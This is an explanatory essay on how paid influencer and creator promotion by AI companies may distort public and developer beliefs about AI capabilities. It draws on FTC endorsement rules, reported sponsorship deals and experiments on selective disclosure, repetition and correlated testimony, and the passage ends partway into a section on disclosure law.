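# How paid promotion distorts public and developer beliefs about AI capabilities

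## What counts as paid promotion of AI, and who pays for it

Paid promotion of artificial intelligence (AI) is any message about an AI product, or about AI as a cause, whose maker received money, goods, access, travel or commission from a party that benefits from the message. The payer is usually a company that sells AI, such as OpenAI (which makes the chatbot ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) or Microsoft (Copilot). These companies pay video makers, newsletter writers, publishers and programmers with a following. Political groups buy similar posts. Build American AI, for example, paid for posts in which parenting influencers praised American AI investment (Tech Oversight, 2026).

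Many people first see what an AI system does when someone else shows them, and some of those demonstrators are sponsored. Testing whether sponsorship leaves audiences with wrong beliefs about AI's abilities requires some knowledge of which messages sponsors paid for, how many there are, and what would make a belief about AI wrong.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising in the United States. Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take for the view of someone other than the advertiser. A material connection is a tie between endorser and seller that could change how much weight the audience gives the endorsement. Cash creates a material connection, and a free product or early access to one can too, whether or not the company asks for praise in return.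 The term "product" also covers a whole industry, so a paid post about how useful AI is in general would fall under the same rules.

Paid promotion includes more than endorsements. An announcer who clearly speaks for a drug company is not making an endorsement as the FTC defines it, because viewers don't mistake the script for the announcer's own opinion. The ad is still paid promotion because the company paid for the message.

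### The forms that payment takes

- Cash sponsorship is the most familiar form. Microsoft pays Alix Earle, who has 12.6 million followers on Instagram and TikTok, to feature Copilot in her videos, according to Forgash (2025), in *Microsoft bets on influencers like Alix Earle to close the gap*. One video, with the caption "Copilot is my mentor & therapist" and the tag #copilotpartner, drew 15.4 million views on TikTok.
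- Affiliate commission gives a publisher a share of each sale that comes through its links. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT*, a news article, carries a notice that the site may earn such commission. The notice is general, and it is no evidence that an AI company paid for that article.
- Free access costs the company very little. The programmer Simon Willison lists the benefits he receives on his weblog, and Willison (2026) includes a weekend's preview of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code for web, along with a desktop AI computer that the chipmaker NVIDIA sent for review. Free usage credits work in the same way.
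- Trips combine access with hospitality. Microsoft covered Willison's flight, hotel and some dinners when it previewed a programming tool in Seattle in September 2025.
- Ambassador schemes reward people for a standing relationship. GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, gave Willison a free ticket to its October 2026 conference through a programme called GitHub Stars.
- Paid articles look like the journalism around them. Force (2026), in *Influencer marketing has an AI trust problem*, warned that AI-generated influencers are getting harder to spot. Force is a marketing executive at the software company Meltwater, and the trade site Social Media Today files the article as sponsored. Publishers also sell lighter fare: The Shade Room, with more than 28 million Instagram followers, ran a sponsored ChatGPT word puzzle, according to 24matins' *OpenAI mise sur les influenceurs pour promouvoir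 ChatGPT* (2026).
- Some promoters are on the payroll. Adobe advertised for an "AI evangelist" at more than $270,000 a year, and Anthropic offered up to $400,000 for a head of product communications, as Angelo (2026), in *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists*, reported.

Employees can mislead people about their connection to a company only when they do not speak under its name. One of the FTC's examples is a robot maker's employee who praises the firm's new product on a hobbyists' forum whose members do not know where the employee works.

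### Where paid promotion stops

In the FTC's example, a customer who buys dog food with her own money and praises it online has not made an endorsement, because her post can't be attributed to the manufacturer. The same is true if a shop gave her a free trial bag that it gave to every regular buyer, without asking for a review. By that reasoning, the free version of ChatGPT does not make its users paid promoters. Early access for a select few is different, because the company chooses who gets it and may choose again.

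Ordinary press coverage isn't paid promotion either, even when it is very favorable. A film review is the critic's own speech and becomes an endorsement only when the producer quotes it in an advertisement. Investor hype is harder to classify, because a shareholder who predicts that a company's AI will transform medicine gains if others believe it, even though no one paid for the prediction. The FTC treats part-ownership as a connection that an expert endorser should disclose. It makes sense to count such statements separately from paid promotion, while noting that the speaker has a financial stake.

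Each message has to be classified separately, because the same person can have a benefit to declare in one and not in another. Willison has written about AI both with and without a benefit to declare, and so have many creators who take occasional deals.

Much of the available data does not distinguish paid posts from unpaid ones. Adweek's *CreatorIQ* reported an early count of 732 million video views in 14 months for creators' posts with tags such as #ChatGPT and #AI, but did not separate posts that a company bought from posts that people made because they liked the tool. Crediting all of those views to marketing would overstate the effect of payment, but if every unlabelled post is treated as spontaneous, hidden advertising gets counted as independent evidence that a product works. *ChatGPT US Online Discourse Initial Deep Dive*, an analysis of public social media posts up to August 2026,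 recommends separately measuring a company's own explanations, media framing, creators' distribution and users' direct experience.

### What companies pay, and how much they buy

The best-known figures come from a February 2026 CNBC report. Google and Microsoft paid some creators between $400,000 and $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months, and other AI brands paid up to $100,000 for a single post, according to Shibu's (2026) account of the report in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*. The $400,000 to $600,000 range is less solid than its fame suggests, because CNBC attributed it to an unnamed person familiar with the deals, according to Plunkett in *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*. The chief executive of Creator Match, a talent agency, said on the record that some of the bigger companies have so much money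 "that they don't care to negotiate."

These are top prices, and a typical fee may well be a twentieth as much. Everything-PR's *How Much Does Influencer Marketing Cost?* (2026) puts ordinary rates at between under $100 and $10,000 or more a post. For creators with a technical audience, the nearest public figure comes from Megan Lieu, a former data scientist who makes videos and posts about technology and careers. Plunkett noted that Lieu told CNBC her biggest sponsorship had been with Anthropic, without giving the sum, and that her largest contracts with any client normally run to about $30,000. Public figures for promoting coding tools are even scarcer.

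HypeAuditor, a firm that analyses influencer accounts, searched Instagram for sponsored posts tagged #chatgpt_partner or #chatgptpartner. It found 61 in June 2026, 122 in July and 141 in August, according to figures that Business Insider published and 24matins relayed. The creators covered fitness, travel, parenting, shopping and careers. One back-to-school campaign showed a parent using ChatGPT to help with maths homework.

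HypeAuditor's count is a minimum, because a search for two exact hashtags misses ChatGPT posts that carry only #ad and paid posts with no label. In Everything-PR's *Influencer Disclosures* (2026), a study of 53 creator posts, 26 of 39 Instagram captions used some kind of partner wording and 7 used #ad. Modash's *Recent influencer collabs with OpenAI* (2026) listed 24 influencers with OpenAI-sponsored content in April, but it counts influencers, while HypeAuditor counts posts, so the two numbers can't be used to show a trend.

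Nobody outside the companies knows the total spent on creators. Ramp's *AI companies are using influencers to market like consumer brands* comes closest to measuring the scale, using payments that businesses make through Ramp's expense system. Those businesses spent about 0.4% of their advertising and marketing budgets on influencers in 2023 and now spend about 1.5%. AI and software companies now spend 2.4%, and most of the increase came within nine months. They account for 28.2% of the influencer spending in Ramp's data, second to consumer brands at 43%. However, Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses, and the figures combine AI laboratories with all other software firms.

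The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that generative AI platforms spent more than $1 billion on digital advertising in the United States in 2025, up 126% from 2024, Shibu wrote. Applying Ramp's 2.4% to that billion gives $24 million, or roughly 40 to 60 deals of the size CNBC described. This estimate is very rough because the two sources cover different companies, years and types of spending, and the total could be several times larger. Still, it suggests that creators remain a small part of what AI companies spend on promotion. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together reportedly spent more than $10 million on Super Bowl slots in February 2026, according to Angelo.

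### Channels that developers follow

Paid promotion of AI is easiest to count on LinkedIn. In mid-2025, Favikon's *B2B Influencer Marketing Case Study* examined 50 LinkedIn posts that carried a "brand partnership" label and the tag #ClaudePartner. Anthropic had paid 31 creators to write them, including 18 hired for two posts each. Most of the creators had between 50,000 and 200,000 followers. Only seven were engineers, product designers or developers; others were career coaches, personal-growth writers and AI commentators. The typical post showed how to use Claude for a task, such as preparing to negotiate a raise. Many promoted Claude's new connection to Google's office software.

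Together, the sponsored posts drew about 74% of the comments their creators usually get. Favikon runs a marketplace for hiring influencers, so it had little reason to exaggerate the shortfall. But comments are a poor guide to belief, since a reader can believe a demonstration without commenting on it.

The most detailed case involving programmers is the launch of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in August 2025. A couple of weeks earlier, OpenAI invited five developers to its headquarters, had them sign a confidentiality agreement, and paid them to spend a couple of hours trying the model while a professional crew filmed them. The five included Willison, who disclosed all this; Theo Browne, who makes programming videos on YouTube; and Shawn Wang of the newsletter and podcast Latent Space. On launch day Willison published a long review in which he called GPT-5 "my new favorite model" and said it "rarely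 screws up."

Nothing suggests that OpenAI bought that verdict, and Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* mentions that one of the reviewers, Browne, "changed tune" after the release. But the company did control who could publish a detailed account on the first day. Material from one afternoon's filming appeared on a blog, a video channel, a newsletter and a podcast, so a developer who followed all four might have counted four separate opinions.

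Podcast sponsorship is harder to count. When a host reads an obvious commercial, the FTC requires no separate disclosure, because listeners already assume it is paid for. A search for disclosure labels would therefore miss those advertisements. The Ankler reports that top LinkedIn creators can make six figures a year from brand deals, but that figure covers all products, and the share from AI is unknown.

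### OpenAI's summer trip

Around 1 August 2026, OpenAI took a group of creators to Wildflower Farms, a resort in New York's Hudson Valley, for two days of product classes, beekeeping and farm-to-table dinners. Rooms there can cost more than $2,000 a night, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI flew influencers to a nature resort to fix its image*. *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andrew Yeung, a commentator on the creator business, guessed the trip cost $10,000 a person and called it a "comms disaster." OpenAI would not tell reporters whether it had paid the creators or expected them to post. It also would not tell Straight Arrow News how many people it had invited or how many had declined, according to the outlet's *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’*. Under the FTC's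 rules, the free stay alone can be a material connection.

The guests were mostly career advisers and technology creators. One of them, Lieu, had therefore worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI within a short period. Commenters attacked the guests over data centres' energy and water use and over jobs. Quartz (2026) also listed OpenAI's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense among the complaints. At least one creator deleted a post. Another guest, Grace McCarrick, defended the trip and called her critics hypocrites for using smartphones and Amazon.

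Followers worried that creators had lost their independence, but hardly any of the reported criticism disputed what the guests showed ChatGPT doing. The episode is good evidence of how people feel about AI companies and those who accept their hospitality, though it does little to show that anyone came away with a false belief about the product. Companies may also have learned from it to hold quieter events, which are harder for outsiders to count. The Week's *OpenAI’s summer camp for influencers backfires* pointed out that Anthropic's smaller creator dinners caused far less fuss.

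### Why companies use creators, and why some creators refuse

OpenAI describes the work as education. According to Quartz, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the retreat let creators use the tools themselves so that they could demonstrate them, and that creators are part of "how people get information and learn about our products today." Microsoft talks more openly about market share. Copilot had 150 million monthly users in late 2025, compared with ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, and Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, Yusuf Mehdi, called it "a challenger brand." Mehdi told Forgash that influencers gave better value than traditional media but offered no figures. According to 24matins, a creator who had worked with OpenAI also described competition for users, telling Business Insider that her audience already used ChatGPT, so the aim was to get people to choose that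 brand over another.

If so, changing beliefs about what AI can do is often a by-product, because a post meant to win users from a rival still has to show the system succeeding at something.

Some creators turn down paid AI promotions. Shibu reported that Jack Lepiarz, who has more than 7 million followers, rejected $20,000 to promote AI image tools and refuses all AI deals because of the technology's effect on people's livelihoods. Refusals like this probably make sponsored creators a group that was already keener on AI than creators overall, but the size of this effect is unknown because companies do not publish the names of those who declined.

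### What a belief about AI capability is

A belief about AI capability is an estimate of how often a given system succeeds at a given task. A full statement of the belief includes the version of the system, the type of task, the conditions (how many attempts, with what help) and the test of success. A team can check the claim "This model fixes 70% of the bugs in our software on the first attempt, as judged by our existing tests", whereas "AI can code" is too vague to be right or wrong. If the model fixes 55 of 100 typical bugs, the 70% estimate was about 15 percentage points too high, with a standard error of about 5 points.

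In everyday speech, "capability" covers several questions that have different answers. In the narrow sense, a system is capable of a task if it can ever do it, so one genuine success is enough to show capability. Reliability is the success rate, *p*. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that works one time in five will therefore succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time, and one success is enough for a video. But a user who needs a job of twenty independent steps to work will get a correct result only about 36% of the time, even if each step is 95% reliable.

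Risk concerns the harm that follows from use, so it depends on more than the failure rate. Suppose a system fails 2% of the time, half the failures go unnoticed, and each unnoticed failure costs $500. The expected loss is $5 per use. A system that fails ten times as often could be safer to adopt if its failures are always obvious and the work is cheap to redo. A system can also cause harm when it works as intended, as with a program that breaks into computer networks on every attempt.

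A promotional video that Forgash described shows how easy it is to confuse these questions. The creator Brandon Edelman asked Copilot whether he would still have to pay off his credit card bills if he died, and it replied, "Yes, debts don't disappear." The clip shows that Copilot can give a prompt, relevant answer to a question about debt. Measuring its reliability would require many such questions and a grader who knows the law. The answer is only half right for the United States, where card companies generally claim against the dead person's estate and relatives who did not share the account usually owe nothing. A viewer who hears "yes" could pay a dead parent's card bill out of her own savings when she doesn't owe it.

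## How a paid message shifts an estimate of what AI can do

Suppose a sponsored video shows an AI agent, a program that works through a task in several steps by itself, fixing a bug. How much the video should raise a viewer's estimate of the agent depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that she would see such a video if the agent were good, divided by the probability if it were bad. Multiplying her earlier odds that the agent is good by this ratio gives her new odds. If a good agent would lead to such a video 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, the ratio is 4, and a viewer who began at even odds should now think it four to one that the agent is good. If the company would have found a successful clip to publish either way, the ratio is 1 and the video should not change her estimate.

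Paid promotion misleads people when they treat a message as stronger evidence than it is. They may not allow for what the sponsor left out, or a claim may feel true because they have heard it so often. They may also trust the speaker too much, or count several paid speakers as independent witnesses. Psychologists and economists have tested each of these errors, but the experiments below used urns, trivia and vaccination messages rather than AI. The direction of each effect probably carries over to AI better than its size.

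### Choosing which attempts to show

Suppose a viewer has no strong opinion about how often a new coding agent succeeds. Her belief is a Beta(2,2) distribution, as if she had already watched the agent succeed twice and fail twice. Her estimated success rate is successes divided by attempts, 2/4 or 0.50. She then watches a sponsored video of the agent completing six out of six tasks. If she takes the video at face value, she adds six successes, and her estimate rises to 8/10, or 0.80.

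Now suppose the sponsor ran 15 attempts and cut the nine failures. On the full record, her estimate would be 8/19, or about 0.42, which is 8 points lower than where she started. The footage she saw was all genuine, but it raised her estimate by 30 points.

A viewer usually can't see the failures, so she has to ask how many attempts the sponsor could choose from. Suppose the video has room for six clips, and the sponsor shows only successes whenever it has at least six.

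| What the viewer knows about the six successes | Her estimate should be |
|---|---|
| The sponsor made only six attempts | 0.80 |
| The sponsor made 15 attempts, and nine failed | 0.42 |
| The sponsor made 15 attempts, with no word on the rest | 0.61 |
| The sponsor made 50 attempts, with no word on the rest | 0.52 |
| The sponsor could always find six successes | 0.50 |

In the third row, she knows only that at least six of the 15 attempts worked. That is weak evidence in the agent's favor, because an agent that almost never works would have had fewer than six successes. With 50 attempts, even a poor agent would succeed six times, so she learns almost nothing from the video. With 15 attempts, taking the video at face value makes her estimate 38 points higher than the one based on the full record. Knowing the number of attempts removes half of that error, even without any detail about the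 failures.

Often she doesn't know the number of attempts either. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the sponsor filmed its first six attempts and that it could always find six successes to show. On her prior belief, six honest attempts would all succeed only one time in 12, whereas a sponsor that picks its clips can always show six successes. After seeing six successes, she should therefore consider picking 12 times as likely as honest filming and raise her estimate only from 0.50 to about 0.52, rather than to the midpoint between 0.50 and 0.80.

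This reasoning is weaker when attempts are expensive. A company can cheaply run a chatbot prompt 600 times and keep the six best answers, but it can't easily do the same with a robot that needs a film crew and a factory floor, so six successes from the robot deserve more weight.

The theory behind the example comes from Milgrom (1981). *Good News and Bad News* models a salesman who has *N* pieces of data about a product and a buyer who can take in only *k* of them. The salesman can't lie, but he can choose which data to report. Milgrom proved that there is an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing strategy alone, where the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable observations. The buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item she saw. She knows *N* and corrects for the omissions, so she isn't fooled on average.

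*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make that correction. In the experiment, 414 students at Columbia and New York University played 30 rounds of a game in which an urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. The letter A, the signal most favourable to red, appeared on 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% of those in a yellow urn. One student, the sender, saw the urn's colour and a random draw of balls, then chose which balls to show another student, the receiver, who estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Everyone knew how many balls the sender could choose from.

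When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance that the urn was red at 0.82 on average, which is correct for a ball drawn at random. When the sender had 50 balls and showed one A, the receivers' average guess fell to 0.64, which was still too high. If every sender showed the best ball available, the right answer would be 0.50, because a yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws about 99.5% of the time.

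Part of that gap was reasonable, because when the urn was yellow, a minority of senders held back balls that would have misled the receiver, even though this lowered their own earnings. Farina and colleagues compared each guess with the best possible guess given what senders actually did. By that standard, receivers were too optimistic by about 5 to 12 percentage points on average in each of the six versions. They knew the evidence was selected and discounted it, but not by enough. In the versions where senders showed a single ball, having 50 to choose from lowered receivers' guesses by about 17 points for an equally good ball, but the correct drop was 26 points.

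Showing more evidence helped receivers only when the sender had few balls to choose from. With ten available, showing three instead of one raised the correlation between receivers' guesses and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 available, the correlation went from 0.23 to 0.15, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A sponsor that shows three polished clips instead of one has not told viewers much more if it picked all three from a large set.

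The students had two advantages over someone watching a sponsored AI video. They knew the number of draws, and they saw the true answer after every round. The figures come from the last 15 rounds, after the students had practised. Ordinary viewers may well correct less, though they can often try the tool themselves, whereas the students could not look inside the urn. Scrupulous senders are probably rarer in advertising than in a student laboratory, because a marketing department that refused to show its best clips would lose customers to one that did.

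### What people make of silence

A product page may give an agent's speed but omit its error rate. Milgrom's other result is about such omissions. If a seller can prove what it knows at no cost, and buyers can tell that it is withholding something, buyers should assume the worst, so the seller should end up disclosing everything.

For example, suppose three coding tools have success rates of 90%, 60% and 30%. If no seller publishes a rate, buyers assume each tool has the average rate, 60%. The seller of the best tool therefore gains by publishing. Buyers then know that the other two tools average 45%, so the seller of the 60% tool gains by publishing too. That leaves only the 30% tool, and buyers can infer its rate even if its seller doesn't publish it.

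In experiments, this chain fails because many people are not suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports on a simple game in which senders could disclose a private fact or stay silent. Senders disclosed good news, withheld bad news, and predicted quite accurately how receivers would respond. Many receivers needed repeated feedback about what silence had concealed before they became suspicious enough of it. A company that hides a poor result from an audience like this is making a sensible business decision.

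Farina and colleagues measured the same mistake. In the versions of their game where the sender could show every ball, receivers who saw none guessed about 10 points too high when there was one ball and 15 points too high when there were three. When the sender showed everything, receivers guessed only 5 points too high with one ball and slightly too low with three. Silence and selection led to mistakes of similar size, but selection caused more error overall because senders with many balls nearly always had something good to show and rarely needed to stay silent. The same is likely true of AI marketing, since a company that can choose among hundreds of tasks seldom has to publish nothing.

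*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment that more closely resembles a product page. Senders had either one or two attributes they could disclose. Senders with two attributes expected receivers to be more suspicious if they disclosed only one, so they disclosed more bad news. But receivers did not become more suspicious. They failed to ask why a sender willing to reveal one attribute had withheld the other. If people read AI advertising in the same way, a detailed claim about speed will not make them wonder about accuracy.

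Milgrom's argument also depends on buyers knowing that there is something to withhold. Milgrom suggested letting *N* vary in a way that nobody could verify but didn't explore that case, which is the usual one in AI promotion. A viewer can't tell whether a company hid its error rate or never measured it, and because the silence may be innocent, full suspicion is harder to justify.

### Hearing the same claim again

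Hearing the same claim again from the same source adds no evidence, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1. People still tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that people process a familiar sentence more easily and mistake that ease, called fluency, for a sign that it is true.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, gave students 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared in every session and the rest were new each time. The students rated how sure they were that each statement was true, from 1 to 7. Their average rating for the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, while ratings for the new ones stayed level. Most of the half-point gain came with the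 second hearing.

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repeating a statement made participants rate it as truer, even when it contradicted facts they knew. But rating a trivia statement as truer is different from raising an estimate of how often an AI succeeds. Someone who has heard ten times that an agent "writes production-ready code" may find the phrase more natural without changing her estimate of the agent's success rate.

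Shared imagery could add to the effect. In *Associative Memory and Belief Formation*, Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann had participants estimate the value of hypothetical companies from a series of news items. Identical pieces of news came with identical stories and images. Participants more readily recalled earlier items that looked like the new one, and their beliefs overreacted. This mechanism differs from illusory truth because the earlier items were real evidence, which participants weighted too heavily. If a campaign sends every creator the same talking points and logo, each new success may similarly remind viewers of earlier successes rather than their own bad experiences with the tool.

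### Trust in a familiar speaker

Horton and Wohl (1956), in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*, described how television viewers came to feel they knew presenters they had never met. Followers of a video creator often feel the same way, and it is reasonable for them to give her opinions weight. If they have watched her praise some gadgets and dismiss others for years, they have some evidence about her judgement.

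That evidence can be written as a likelihood ratio. Suppose that, when no one is paying her, a reviewer praises a good tool with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Her praise then multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If she praises whatever a sponsor pays her to praise, her paid praise has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Readers make a mistake when they apply the ratio from her unpaid reviews to a paid one. They can correct for this if they recognise the advertisement, but labels do not always help them do so.

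The effect of the speaker is hard to separate from the effect of the message, because well-known people also reach more people. In *When Celebrities Speak*, Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019) separated the two in Indonesia, where 46 celebrities and organisations let the researchers post messages promoting vaccination from their Twitter accounts at random times. The experiment relied on how Twitter displayed reposts. When a user reposted someone else's repost, followers saw the original author but not the person in between. Some users therefore saw that a message came from a celebrity, while others saw a similar message that had also passed through a celebrity's account but carried only an ordinary person's name.

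Users were 72% more likely to like or pass on a message with much the same content when they could see the celebrity's name on it. Citing a medical source, which ought to make a message more credible, cut reposts by 27%. The experiment measured likes and reposts rather than belief, and the messages were true and served public health, so it doesn't show that celebrities can make people believe false things about a product.

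### Counting several paid voices as independent

Five favourable reviews are much stronger evidence than one if the reviewers tested the tool separately and nobody paid them. With the reviewer described above, each review multiplies the odds that the tool is good by about 2.7, and five multiply them by about 135. A reader who started at even odds should then be 99% sure that it is good.

If sponsors pay half of all reviewers, chosen at random, without labeling the paid reviews, the chance that a reviewer praises a good tool rises to 0.9, and the chance for a bad tool rises to 0.65. Each positive review now multiplies the odds that the tool is good by only 1.38. Five positive reviews multiply the odds by about 5, so the reader should be 84% sure the tool is good. She would need about 15 reviews, all positive, to return to 99%.

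That calculation applies only if sponsors choose reviewers one by one. Suppose instead that a sponsor either paid all five reviewers or paid none, with equal probability. The average share of paid reviewers is the same as before, but a bad tool now gets five favourable reviews about 50% of the time, compared with 12% when the payments were independent. A reader who sees five favourable reviews should therefore be only 57% sure that the tool is good.

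| How the five reviews came about | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the tool is good |
|---|---|---|
| Five unpaid reviewers tested it separately | 135 | 99% |
| Sponsors paid half of all reviewers, independently | 5.1 | 84% |
| Five unpaid people repeated one reviewer's test | 2.7 | 73% |
| One sponsor paid all five or none, with equal probability | 1.3 | 57% |
| One sponsor certainly paid all five | 1.0 | 50% |

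If a sponsor buys either all of the reviews or none, ten unanimously favourable reviews should leave the reader 53% sure, less sure than five would, because agreement on that scale suggests a paid campaign. Four favourable reviews and one critical review should make her 94% sure, far more than five favourable ones would, because the critical review shows that no sponsor bought the whole group. However, a sponsor could also pay for a little criticism.

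In the model, makers of bad tools buy campaigns as often as makers of good ones, an assumption that is unfavorable to advertisers. Economists have long argued that a good product earns more repeat business, so its maker can afford to advertise more, which makes the advertising itself a signal of quality. If makers of good tools buy the campaign 60% of the time and makers of bad tools 40%, the five reviews justify 65% confidence instead of 57%, which is still far below 99%.

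People do badly at this kind of discounting even when nothing is hidden from them. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated signals. In one condition, participants saw the first computer's signal directly, along with three reports that each averaged that signal with a new one. If the first signal is 12 and the other three are 8, the correct average is 9. But the participant sees 12, 10, 10 and 10, and averaging those gives 10.5 because the first signal is included in all four numbers. Most participants had the skill to work out the hidden signals with simple arithmetic, but many didn't do so, and their estimates were too close to the shared signal. Estimates improved a great deal when the researchers drew attention to the underlying signals, so the main difficulty seems to be noticing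 the overlap.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found the same failure with articles. Readers were as confident in a conclusion when several articles relied on one original source as when each article had its own source. Even readers who had just said that separate sources were more believable showed this failure.

The reviews by the five developers whom OpenAI invited to try GPT-5 before its launch fall between the rows of the table. Each developer could form an opinion, so the reviews should get a ratio above 1. But OpenAI chose all five developers and arranged the session, so their reviews together provide more evidence than one independent review but less than five.

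### How much advertising changes what people do

An error that is clear in a laboratory can still be too small to matter in a market. The best field experiments on advertising found average effects well below what the industry had assumed.

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, studied the advertisements that eBay bought beside search results. When eBay stopped paying for searches that contained its own name, nearly all of the lost clicks came back through the free results, so those advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit. For other searches, the researchers switched the advertisements off in some American regions and kept them on elsewhere. The advertisements led new and infrequent customers to buy more, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers who would have bought anyway. On average, eBay lost about 63 cents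 of each dollar it spent on these advertisements.

Ordinary sales data had made the advertising look hugely profitable. People who click on an advertisement for guitars already want a guitar, so comparing clickers with non-clickers credits the advertisement with sales that would have happened anyway. Anyone who treats views of AI videos as a measure of persuasion makes the same mistake, because people who choose to watch a video about ChatGPT are likely to think well of it already.

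*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated how TV advertising affected sales for 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. For the median brand, the elasticity was about 0.014, which means that doubling its advertising would raise sales by about 1%. Many of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and some were negative. For more than 80% of brands, the last dollar of advertising returned less than a dollar, and advertising as a whole paid for itself at only a third of brands.

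A low return shows that an advertisement's effect was worth less than it cost, not that it had no effect. Both studies also measured purchases rather than beliefs. A viewer might believe, after seeing an advertisement, that an agent succeeds 80% of the time and still not buy it, because her employer chooses her software. Or she might buy it because the advertisement reminded her that it exists, without changing her estimate of how often it succeeds. Small effects on sales make large effects on belief less likely but don't rule them out.

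Causal evidence on influencers is thinner. *Tweeting as a Marketing Tool* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which a media company randomly varied how it promoted its television programmes on the Chinese site Weibo. Some programmes got no posts, some got posts from the company, and some also got reposts by influential users whom the researchers had recruited. The company's posts raised viewing directly. The influencers' reposts raised it when the original post contained real information about the programme, and they were better than the company's posts at bringing in new followers. This suggests that influencers can change behaviour, though here they did so partly by passing on facts.

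The Indonesian vaccination campaign comes closer to measuring belief. In telephone surveys, followers exposed by chance to more of the messages held fewer false beliefs about vaccines. The researchers later called this evidence suggestive, which seems right. It is also somewhat encouraging, because it means a familiar speaker can reduce false beliefs as well as spread them.

### Why AI may be different, and how to find out

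Packaged food and eBay are familiar. People have bought yogurt for years, so they weigh one more advertisement against everything they remember about yogurt. A belief based on long experience might be a Beta(200,200) distribution instead of a Beta(2,2). The same six selected successes, taken at face value, would then raise the estimate from 0.50 to 0.507, compared with 0.80 for the viewer who knew nothing about the coding agent.

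Some field evidence fits this pattern. eBay's advertisements worked on new and infrequent customers but not on regular ones. Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, found that television advertisements for a new yogurt, Yoplait 150, influenced households that had never tried it but had little effect on those that had. If promotion of AI tools works like advertising for the new yogurt, averages from 288 established brands will understate its effect on beliefs about AI.

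The other reason to expect a larger effect is that AI is harder to judge than yogurt. You can tell whether you like a yogurt from one spoonful, but you can predict very little about a chatbot's next hundred answers from one good one, and a user who asks about tax law may never find out that the answer was wrong. Suppose the viewer whose estimate the video moved to 0.80 now tries the agent herself, and its true success rate is 40%. After ten attempts with four successes, her estimate is still 0.60. Bringing it down to 0.44 takes about a hundred attempts, even if she recognises every failure.

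Several things may limit how much paid promotion distorts beliefs about AI. Many chatbots are free, so anyone can test simple tasks within minutes, and a user who sees the system fail at her own work is likely to give that more weight than a stranger's video. Rival companies advertise against each other, journalists report failures, and a single sponsored post is a small part of what people hear about AI. Systems also improve quickly, so someone whose opinion dates from an older version may be too pessimistic. A selected demonstration could make her estimate more accurate, even though it is poor evidence. Promotion probably has its largest effect on beliefs about long or specialised tasks, which few people can easily check, and a much smaller effect on beliefs about everyday use.

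A fairly simple experiment could prove that guess wrong. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch a sponsored demonstration of an AI tool, a demonstration that includes the tool's failures, or an unrelated video. They would then ask participants how many out of 100 tasks of a stated kind the tool will complete at the first attempt. They would ask again after participants had used the tool for an hour, and again a month later. They would also run the same test with a familiar product for comparison. If individual answers typically vary by about 25 points, detecting an average shift of 3 points would take roughly 1,100 people in each group, which is easily feasible for an online survey.

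The case for a large effect would be much weaker if the sponsored video moved estimates by only a point or two, if it moved them no more for AI than for the familiar product, or if the gap closed after an hour of use. If the video moved estimates by 10 points or more, and the shift was still there a month later among people who had since tried the tool, the averages from eBay and television would be a poor guide to AI.

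## How often paid content is labelled, and what labels do to readers

Viewers can discount a demonstration if they know that a company paid for it. Regulators try to make sure they know through disclosure labels such as "ad" or "paid partnership". A label can correct a viewer's estimate of an AI tool only if the creator adds it and the viewer notices it, understands that someone is trying to persuade them, and lowers their estimate by about the right amount. Researchers have studied labels on posts about clothes, food and banks far more than on posts about AI, and they have rarely measured whether labels change factual beliefs about any product.

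### What the law requires

In the United States, endorsers must clearly disclose any material connection that their audience would not expect. The FTC explains this duty in its endorsement guides, last updated in July 2023, according to National Law Review's *FTC Warns 10 Companies to Comply with the Consumer Review Rule* (2026). A separate, newer rule targets fake reviews and testimonials. In December 2025, FTC staff warned ten companies that they might be breaking it. Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) put the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation.

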